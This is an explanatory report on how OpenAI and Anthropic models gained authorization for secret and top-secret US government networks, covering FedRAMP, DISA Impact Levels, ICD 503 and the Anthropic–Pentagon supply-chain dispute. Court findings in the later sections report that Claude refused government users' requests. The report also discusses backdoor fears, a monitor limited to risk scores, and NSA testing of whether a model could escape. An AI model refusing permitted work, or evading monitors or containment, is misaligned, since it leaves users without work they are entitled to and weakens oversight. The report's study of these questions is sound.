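# Accreditation of commercial AI models for classified and top-secret US networks

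## How a cloud service is authorized to handle government secrets

Commercial AI models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, run on US government networks that hold secret and top-secret information. Under US classification rules, information is Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Agencies keep much of this information on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks, so a model that analysts or soldiers use there has to run on computers inside the network. A government official first has to approve the system the model belongs to. This approval is called an authorization to operate (ATO), and the older term is "accreditation". Most of the models reached classified networks through approvals granted to the cloud services and platforms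 that host them.

By signing an authorization, the official accepts the risk of running the system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines authorizations in its October 2024 directive ICD 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, as management decisions that "explicitly accept a defined level of risk" from running a system at a particular level of security in a specific environment. The 2008 version had nearly the same sentence about "accreditation decisions", a term ODNI replaced when it amended the directive in 2015.

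Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing cloud services, explained in FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?* that the review tests only whether protections for federal data are in place, not whether software works as intended. A chatbot that gets half its answers wrong could therefore pass if it protects the data. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, adds that the review covers people, processes and technology together, in one system with one mission, rather than the model alone. If other people use the same software for another mission, they need another authorization to operate (ATO).

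### Three schemes

The data a cloud service handles determines which official decides whether to authorize it and which rules apply. All the schemes draw their safeguards, called controls, from one catalogue, Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Scheme | Data covered | Who decides | Rules used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm | FedRAMP reviews the service; each agency's own official authorizes its use | NIST controls, High baseline |
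| Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5 | IL2: public and non-critical information. IL4: controlled unclassified information. IL5: more sensitive unclassified information and national security systems | DISA authorizes the cloud service provisionally; a military official authorizes each system that runs on it | FedRAMP baseline, with Defense Department additions at IL4 and IL5 |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified data up to Secret | DISA, then a military official | FedRAMP High baseline plus Defense Department additions |
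| "IL7" (informal) | Defense systems classified above Secret | No such DISA level exists | No published Impact Level rules |
| ICD 503 | Top-secret intelligence, and other systems that intelligence agencies run | An authorizing official at the agency concerned | Standards that ODNI's chief information officer issues |

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) was created in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. It covers only unclassified data, and even for that data its approval has never required anyone to use a product. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the federal government.

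The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the military scheme, under rules in its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017) and that guide's successors. There is no IL1 or IL3 because, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, public data without security concerns needs no category and the department folded IL3 into IL4. DISA's approval is "provisional" because the military organization that builds a system on the cloud still needs its own approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, fairly describes its DISA authorization as a reusable certification that reduces the time a customer needs to authorize a system. For IL6, Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a review that starts from a FedRAMP High authorization and adds the department's own controls.

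Vendors and journalists sometimes use "IL7" for systems above Secret. DISA removed a section called "Beyond Level 6" from its guide "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Anyone assessing a claim that a product holds "IL7" therefore needs to ask which official authorized it and under what rules.

ICD 503 applies to any system that handles Sensitive Compartmented Information, the intelligence that agencies restrict further to protect their sources and methods. A military system that takes in raw intelligence needs both military and intelligence authorizations. Carroll expects such double approvals to become more common as AI systems combine military and intelligence data.

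### From sorting the data to the signature

Authorization begins with sorting data by the harm its loss would cause. ODNI rates the potential impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. For military systems, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) guides "mission owners", the organizations that put systems in the cloud, in choosing an Impact Level. The choice leaves room for judgment. IL4 and IL5 both cover controlled unclassified information, and the choice between them depends on whether the system counts as a national security system. Carroll notes that commanders tend to see their own systems as critical, and that most programs build their development environments to IL5 as a precaution because moving up midway costs more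 than starting there.

Next comes the choice of controls. The NIST catalogue has more than 1,000, and a typical military or intelligence system must meet several hundred. Four examples give the flavor:

- AC-2, account management: the organization decides who may have an account, reviews the accounts and removes those that people no longer need.
- SC-7, boundary protection: the system monitors and controls traffic at its outer edge and at key points inside.
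- SC-8, transmission confidentiality and integrity: the system protects data while it travels, usually by encryption.
- SI-2, flaw remediation: the organization finds flaws, reports them and installs fixes within a set time.

The supplier puts the controls in place and collects evidence that they work, such as scan results, access policies and written descriptions of procedures. An assessor then checks the evidence. Under ICD 503, the authorizing official appoints the assessor and may not hold both roles. FedRAMP and the Defense Department rely on outside firms, and ProPublica has reported that the supplier hires and pays them.

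Almost no system meets every requirement, so the package includes a list of unresolved weaknesses. Traditionally, this list is the Plan of Action and Milestones, which gives a promised date for each repair. FedRAMP's 2026 rules replaced it with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses". FedRAMP explained that suppliers had mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway.

Under ICD 503, the official then authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions, or does not authorize it, giving written reasons in each case. The official must be a government employee and weighs security against mission needs, budget, schedule, counterintelligence and civil liberties. A deputy may sign for systems with a low or moderate potential impact, but not a high one. The official must approve a system separately on each network, so approval on an unclassified network does not cover the same software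 on a top-secret one.

Monitoring must continue for as long as the system runs, but Carroll finds it one of the least consistently executed parts of the process, more than a decade after it became a formal requirement. Officials instead rely on authorizations of one to three years and review the system again when they expire. Significant changes are supposed to trigger an earlier review, but nobody has defined "significant" precisely. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called an ATO a "snapshot in time" of software that changes with every patch.

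### What a new AI service inherits

Every authorization has a boundary, which defines the hardware, software and services it covers. A product that runs on an authorized platform can count some safeguards as met because the platform provides them, so its developers don't have to collect several hundred pieces of evidence from scratch. These safeguards are called inherited controls. According to Carroll, applications designed for such a platform inherit more than 80 percent of their controls. Under ICD 503, which encourages this practice, ODNI keeps central repositories of inheritable controls and tells agencies to accept one another's assessments without retesting unless the authorizing official sees a need. Agencies should still test whatever differs in the new setting.

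Suppose that a cloud company already runs a data center region for secret data and wants to add an AI service to it. The company proved the building's physical security, including its guards, locks and visitor logs, when it first sought authorization for the region, so the new service inherits all of it. The service also inherits most of the security of the cloud itself, including its servers, network defenses, encryption keys and the system that checks users' identities. But the company must show that it has connected the new service properly, for example that the service's logs reach the shared logging system.

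The managed AI service is the software that takes in a user's text, runs the model and returns an answer. Because the service is new, the company must provide evidence of who can access it, how data moves between its parts, where that data is encrypted, whether the service stores what users type, and how quickly engineers patch it. An agency that builds an application on top of the service, such as a search tool for intelligence analysts, must document the application's user accounts and the data it feeds in, and get its own official to sign.

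The model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, are stored as a very large file inside the AI service. The company has to show who can read, copy or replace that file, as with any other sensitive data. But the ordinary controls do little to examine what the model learned in training.

These numbers give an AI company a strong reason to use the platform of a provider that already has an authorization. "There are hundreds and hundreds of controls that somebody's got to be responsible for," Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told FedScoop in 2025. So OpenAI's models reached government networks through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's through Palantir and Amazon. Everyone higher in the stack also depends on how well assessors originally examined the layers below.

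### Microsoft's GCC High

That examination can go wrong, as it did with Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive unclassified data. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reconstructed what happened from internal memos, logs, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

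The Justice Department authorized GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data travels from server to server and where encryption protects it. Microsoft replied that this was too challenging for every service, so the reviewers narrowed the request to one, the email system Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where the system encrypts and decrypts data along the route. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get complete information either. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, Conrad ended the engagement and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

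A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing two of the many services, found problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that several agencies already used the product and a refusal would have affected them. The reviewers had lost any real power to refuse by then, because FedRAMP's rules had let agencies deploy the product during the long review.

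Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had never received the team's critical findings and has since met the conditions. John Bergin, its main contact for the review, blamed the lack of any standard for how to draw the diagrams, though he conceded that Microsoft had not drawn them as FedRAMP wanted. Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer the questions about GCC High, but wrote that FedRAMP's role in general is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to judge. The case looks worse by that standard, because FedRAMP authorized GCC High without enough information to tell whether it was secure. This does not prove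 that the product was insecure.

GCC High is a separate product from Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its government clouds, and ProPublica reported nothing about Azure OpenAI. The case is indirectly relevant to classified systems. If DISA's review for secret data starts from a FedRAMP High authorization, a gap in that authorization can carry over into the one for secret data unless DISA's reviewers catch it.

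### Too slow as well

People who build military software mostly complain that authorization is slow and repetitive. Carroll calls the process "ineffective, slow, duplicative, and in need of reform", and says much of the delay comes before the formal review starts. A program must first find an available official with the right authority, and there is no directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with differing forms and expectations. An official may accept an earlier assessment by a colleague in another service but has little incentive to, so programs often redo the package, according to Carroll.

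Carroll looked for baseline data on how long authorizations take and found none, so the brief relies on documents and practitioners' accounts. Its closest thing to a measurement is one cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for logins or access to portals. The survey is weak evidence for average timelines. The brief makes a stronger case that delay itself harms security. An Amazon employee told Carroll that the wait for approvals holds back more secure designs from the company's secret and top-secret regions.

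The review of GCC High was both slow and weak, taking more than four and a half years and ending without the diagrams. Both problems stem from a shortage of people who understand the technology, the threats and the paperwork at once. Where such people are missing, Carroll writes, a package that "looks right" gets through more easily, whether or not the system is secure. AI is likely to worsen the shortage, because judging a model's training data takes very different skills from filling in the package. FedRAMP was down to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget when ProPublica examined it.

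### What changed in 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP has responded with a new route called 20x. Suppliers use largely automated checks against "Key Security Indicators" to show that their safeguards work, instead of describing them at length. They also no longer need an agency to sponsor them. *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, by the assessment firm Schellman, lists that requirement among the biggest barriers in the old route. Demand immediately exceeded what the staff could handle. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot, in the summer of 2025, received 26 complete submissions and that FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 of them during that phase.

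AI services got a fast lane in August 2025. FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers if the service met five conditions:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- a guarantee that customer data stays separate, and that nothing a model learns from it leaves the customer's environment without permission
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
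- availability through GSA's purchasing schedule
- readiness to meet the 20x requirements within two months

Only the second concerns the model, and it covers where data goes, not how the model behaves. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had reached the Moderate level.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 then renamed Low to Class B, Moderate to Class C and High to Class D, and added a new entry level, Class A, below them. FedRAMP also began to call its own approval a "certification". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) says this was to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate. The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and applications under the old route close in June 2027.

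20x has not yet reached the level that matters for classified work. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in early November that the AI search company Perplexity had won the first full Class C certification. ChatGPT held a pilot certification in the same class, Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B, and Anthropic had begun the process. No service had Class D certification. FedRAMP had released draft requirements for a Class D pilot for comment only in October, and it planned to open the class formally in early 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026), though even then the class will cover only unclassified services.

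For military systems, the main change came in September 2025, when the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It replaces periodic checklists with automation, continuous monitoring and a shorter set of critical controls, and it encourages programs to inherit controls and reuse assessments. Carroll judges it the most comprehensive reform yet but too recent to evaluate, and expects it to help most with cloud software that already fits an established platform, as many hosted AI services do. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered department-wide deadlines for authorizations, an appeal route for delayed ones and written justification for delays. These requirements apply only to military officials, not to the intelligence agency officials who decide on top-secret systems under ICD 503. Carroll notes, however, that the intelligence agencies'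 process can already be faster, with a single procedure and fewer offices to get through.

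## How OpenAI's models reached secret and top-secret networks

OpenAI's models first reached a top-secret network through Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that already ran clouds for classified data. Waters (2021) reported in *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* that the top-secret version of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, opened to government customers in August 2021. To offer GPT-4 there, Microsoft had to add the model and Azure OpenAI, the service that runs it, to a cloud agencies could already use.

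### GPT-4 without the internet

William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions and technologies, announced the deployment on May 7, 2024, at an AI expo in Washington. According to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024), his team started in 2022, unsure how to do it, and spent 18 months on the work, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The service had gone live the previous Thursday on a network that only the US government can reach, and about 10,000 people could in theory get access.

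Microsoft claimed that no major language model had previously run fully cut off from the internet. This can be true only if "major" excludes the smaller open models that people were already running on disconnected computers.

US intelligence officials badly wanted such a tool. The CIA already had a chatbot for unclassified work, and Sheetal Patel, one of its assistant directors, had told a conference that countries were racing to use generative AI on their intelligence and that the first to do so would win. The chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had doubts about the technology's accuracy rather than its security. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the scientist, known publicly as "Adam C", called language models "a really sketchy technology" for analysts, who have a duty to be right.

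The air gap keeps secrets from flowing out to the internet, but a model can still leak them to other users on the same network. If Microsoft had kept training GPT-4 on what analysts typed, the model's weights could have absorbed details of one operation, and the model might then have repeated them to someone not authorized to know about it. Microsoft therefore kept the model static, so it reads a question or a file to answer, but its weights don't change. "You don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking," Chappell told Manson.

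Press accounts differed on whether agencies could train the model themselves. Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reported that users could not, because the model was air-gapped. But an air gap only blocks connections and doesn't prevent training, and in DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) Chappell said that customers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. Microsoft later described the service in a way that fits both accounts, saying that nothing a user types changes the model unless the customer deliberately fine-tunes it. An agency that fine-tunes a model on secret files again risks leaking their contents to people who use that version, so it has to restrict access.

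The service was live, but analysts could not yet use it for their work. Manson reported that the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it. Chappell would not predict a date because "the government has a say". He told DefenseScoop that the government controlled the accreditation process, which would cover how agencies deployed the tool and how it presented information to users.

### Authorization at each level

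Microsoft first obtained authorization for Azure OpenAI in Azure Government, its unclassified government cloud. In *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024), posted on August 12, the company announced that the service had joined that cloud's existing FedRAMP High authorization. On September 3 it updated the post to add that DISA had approved the service at IL4 and IL5. Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, later dated all of these approvals to September in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). He probably merged the two dates, since the original post shows that FedRAMP High came in August.

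The top-secret authorization followed on January 16, 2025. Microsoft announced in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) that 26 more products in its top-secret cloud, including Azure OpenAI, had received authorization under ICD 503. Microsoft did not say which agency's official had signed the authorization or what the testers had examined.

GPT-4 had been on the top-secret cloud for about eight months by then. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* describes the May deployment as one for testing, without accreditation for wider use. Eight months is only a rough measure of the review's length because Microsoft gave the date of its announcement, not of the signature. Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in May, but in January it promoted GPT-4o, whose first version dates from May 13, 2024, after the deployment. The official had authorized a service, and Microsoft could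 offer a newer model through it.

The last authorization, for secret data, came in early February 2025, when DISA authorized Azure OpenAI at IL6. Microsoft announced it on April 16. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* confirms both dates. Phillips named the data company Palantir as an early adopter on both classified clouds.

### Why ChatGPT was still not cleared

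In February 2026, more than a year after Azure OpenAI's top-secret authorization, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, unlike Anthropic's Claude, was not cleared for top-secret use. This is consistent with Microsoft's announcements because ChatGPT and Azure OpenAI are different products. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application, with its own user accounts, file storage and servers, while Azure OpenAI belongs to Microsoft and runs inside Microsoft's authorization boundary. An assessment of how Microsoft stores prompts and controls access to the weights does not cover OpenAI's practices. An intelligence agency could therefore use GPT-4o through Azure on a top-secret network while ChatGPT had no authorization there.

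By September 2026 the main publicly announced authorizations were as follows.

| Product | Who runs the service | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Microsoft | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5, IL6 and ICD 503, across three separate clouds |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | OpenAI | FedRAMP 20x Moderate |
| ChatGPT Mil | Defense Department platform, with OpenAI | IL5 |

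Amazon needed a separate approval to run OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its service for hosting AI models, even though Microsoft had held the equivalent approvals for almost two years. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the approval on June 25, 2026, and listed the model families it covered.

An authorization can also allow models that its documents don't name. Azure Machine Learning, another of the 26 products from January 2025, lets agencies run open-source models on the top-secret cloud or bring their own. The official who signed for it approved the platform without knowing which models agencies would choose.

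### How new models get in

New models can follow quickly once a service is authorized. Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available on its secret and top-secret clouds on January 15, 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI released it to the public. In *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026), Microsoft said government customers had prompted an "accelerated release timeline". It mentioned no new authorization, which suggests that officials treated GPT-5.2 as a change within an approved service. Microsoft did not describe any government review of the model itself.

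OpenAI has been more explicit about its own unclassified products. It adds features through FedRAMP's Significant Change Notification process, in which a supplier notifies the government of a change instead of applying for a new authorization. OpenAI acknowledges a gap between the government and commercial versions of its products and has promised to narrow it.

The delay before a model reaches a government cloud depends more on the host and the model than on how secret the data is. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) dates GPT-5.6's public release to July 9, 2026. Two of its three versions, Terra and Luna, reached Amazon's unclassified government cloud on August 24, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That release did not include Sol, the strongest version. Microsoft's unclassified government cloud got all three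 on September 9, according to the company's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). GPT-5.6 took longer to reach either cloud than GPT-5.2 had taken to reach the top-secret cloud.

Azure Government also offers fewer OpenAI models than Microsoft's commercial cloud. In the spring of 2026, the newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's list for Azure Government was GPT-5.1, while its commercial list went up to GPT-5.5. Availability can also differ between Azure Government's two data center regions. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*, GPT-4o mini was at one point available in Arizona but not in Virginia.

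Microsoft also retires old models from Azure Government on a different schedule from its commercial cloud. It planned to retire the first version of GPT-4o from Azure Government on March 31, 2026, six months before some commercial customers would lose it. An agency that has thoroughly tested an application with one model may have to switch the application to another model within two years, under the same authorization.

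### OpenAI's own agreement for classified work

For most of this period OpenAI left classified customers to Microsoft. In October 2025 the two companies revised their partnership, giving OpenAI the right to offer its API, through which other software calls its models, to US national security customers on any cloud. In late February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon to supply models for classified work. It published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

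The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI kept three kinds of technical control:

- The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as drones or field computers.
- OpenAI runs its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that look for prohibited uses, and does not have to supply a model with the safeguards removed.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

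The second and third give OpenAI a view of classified use that it did not have in Microsoft's top-secret cloud, where Microsoft promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI wrote that it had earlier held back from a classified contract because its safeguards were not ready. Yet by then its models had been available for top-secret work through Azure for more than a year.

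OpenAI set red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department cannot loosen the limit later by changing its policy. It also argues that the cloud-only rule excludes fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. This argument holds only for weapons that must operate without a connection, since others could rely on a link to a data center.

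On March 2 the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

A contract sets out what the customer may do with a model, but the system that runs the model still needs an authorization. OpenAI turned to Amazon, which has classified clouds, and on March 17 announced a deal to sell its models through Amazon's cloud for classified and unclassified government work, Sriram reported for Reuters. In May, the Pentagon included OpenAI in a wider set of agreements for its secret and more highly classified networks, according to the broadcaster DW.

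OpenAI received its first FedRAMP authorization in its own name in April 2026. This authorization, at the Moderate level, is much more modest, but it covers both the API and ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI also offered a current model, GPT-5.5, in its FedRAMP environment from the day of the announcement, while Azure Government customers were still using older models.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

The military had meanwhile opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its more than 3 million personnel can use commercial AI for unclassified work. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add a custom version of ChatGPT, running on already authorized government cloud infrastructure (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

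In June, OpenAI still expected to launch ChatGPT Mil in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It opened on August 31, after almost seven months of work. The Department of War announced that it was accredited at IL5 and suggested using it for tasks such as planning, policy and logistics. xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil the same day at the same level, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

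GPT-5.2 had reached Microsoft's top-secret cloud much faster, but Microsoft was adding it to a service that was already authorized, while ChatGPT Mil was a new product that needed its own environment and accreditation.

The best public account of the testing comes from a former defense official who had worked on such tests and spoke anonymously in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The official called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing power, track users and their differing security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Checking whether the model could get out goes beyond the usual questions about access and encryption because it treats the model itself as a possible security risk.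 However, the official was describing how the department prepares frontier models for the portal in general, and the department released no test results for ChatGPT Mil.

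## How Claude and its successors entered classified systems

Anthropic's Claude reached secret networks through Palantir's software. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 in Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which applies language models to an organization's own data. About three months later, DISA authorized Azure OpenAI for secret data.

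An analyst works in AIP, which connects to Claude through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running machine-learning models. All three run in a Palantir environment on Amazon's cloud.

| Layer | Company | Approval named in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | AWS | DISA accreditation at IL6 |
| SageMaker, which runs the model | AWS | "Accredited", with no level given |
| Environment that hosts AIP | Palantir | DISA accreditation at IL6 |
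| Claude 3 and 3.5 | Anthropic | None |

Anthropic needed no IL6 authorization of its own because it supplied Claude to Palantir, which ran the model in a system that DISA had already approved. The companies did not describe what reviewers had asked about Claude before Palantir added it.

### FedStart and Claude Gov

Palantir also sells other software companies the use of its authorized environment through a program called FedStart. Their products run inside that environment and inherit most of their security controls from it. Anthropic joined in April 2025 to offer the Claude chat application for unclassified data at FedRAMP High and IL5. OpenAI took the slower route of getting its own authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, which it received a year later.

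More approvals followed in June 2025, when GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for work at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. The date comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon. The court did not name the cloud that hosted Claude, but these schemes authorize cloud services, so the approval probably covered a hosted service that offers Claude rather than the model itself.

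By then the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which it had accessed through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does.

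The usage policy was also looser. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce those two limits only through its contracts, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed.

It is less clear whether Claude ran on top-secret networks. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that it was cleared for top-secret use, but the 2024 announcement mentions only IL6, and the court's list of Anthropic's approvals includes no authorization under ICD 503. The list does include a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted after 18 months of vetting. That clearance lets Anthropic support classified projects but does not approve any of its products for use on a network.

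### The dispute over terms of use

The conflict began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

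Anthropic gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

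The Pentagon mainly objected to any supplier limiting military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably worry about having to do that in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

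At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats rested on conflicting views of whether Claude was a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the company received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract with the words "we are very close here".

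Michael justified the designation partly on technical grounds in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors (hidden behaviors activated by a trigger). Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once a customer has deployed it. Updating a model requires replacing it entirely, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before operational use.

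The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly build its own policy views into a model before delivery.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
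| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | August 27, 2026, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The district court in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. The court also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

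A month later the appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

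The two courts drew on much of the same history. The district court described one case in which Claude refused government users. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was running the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The refusals are therefore weaker evidence about Claude on military networks. But the appeals court's worry applies even without bad faith or remote access, because training alone can make a model refuse an order. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

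Katsas's concern applies to every language model, including the ones that replaced Claude. OpenAI's agreement even lets the company run its own safeguards on classified work, which gives it more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The clearest difference was that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. The Pentagon could therefore exclude a product it had authorized, without finding a fault in the cloud, encryption or access controls that the authorization covered.

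CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, called the ruling troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13 when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration sees the dispute as a matter of military command. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, MeriTalk reported.

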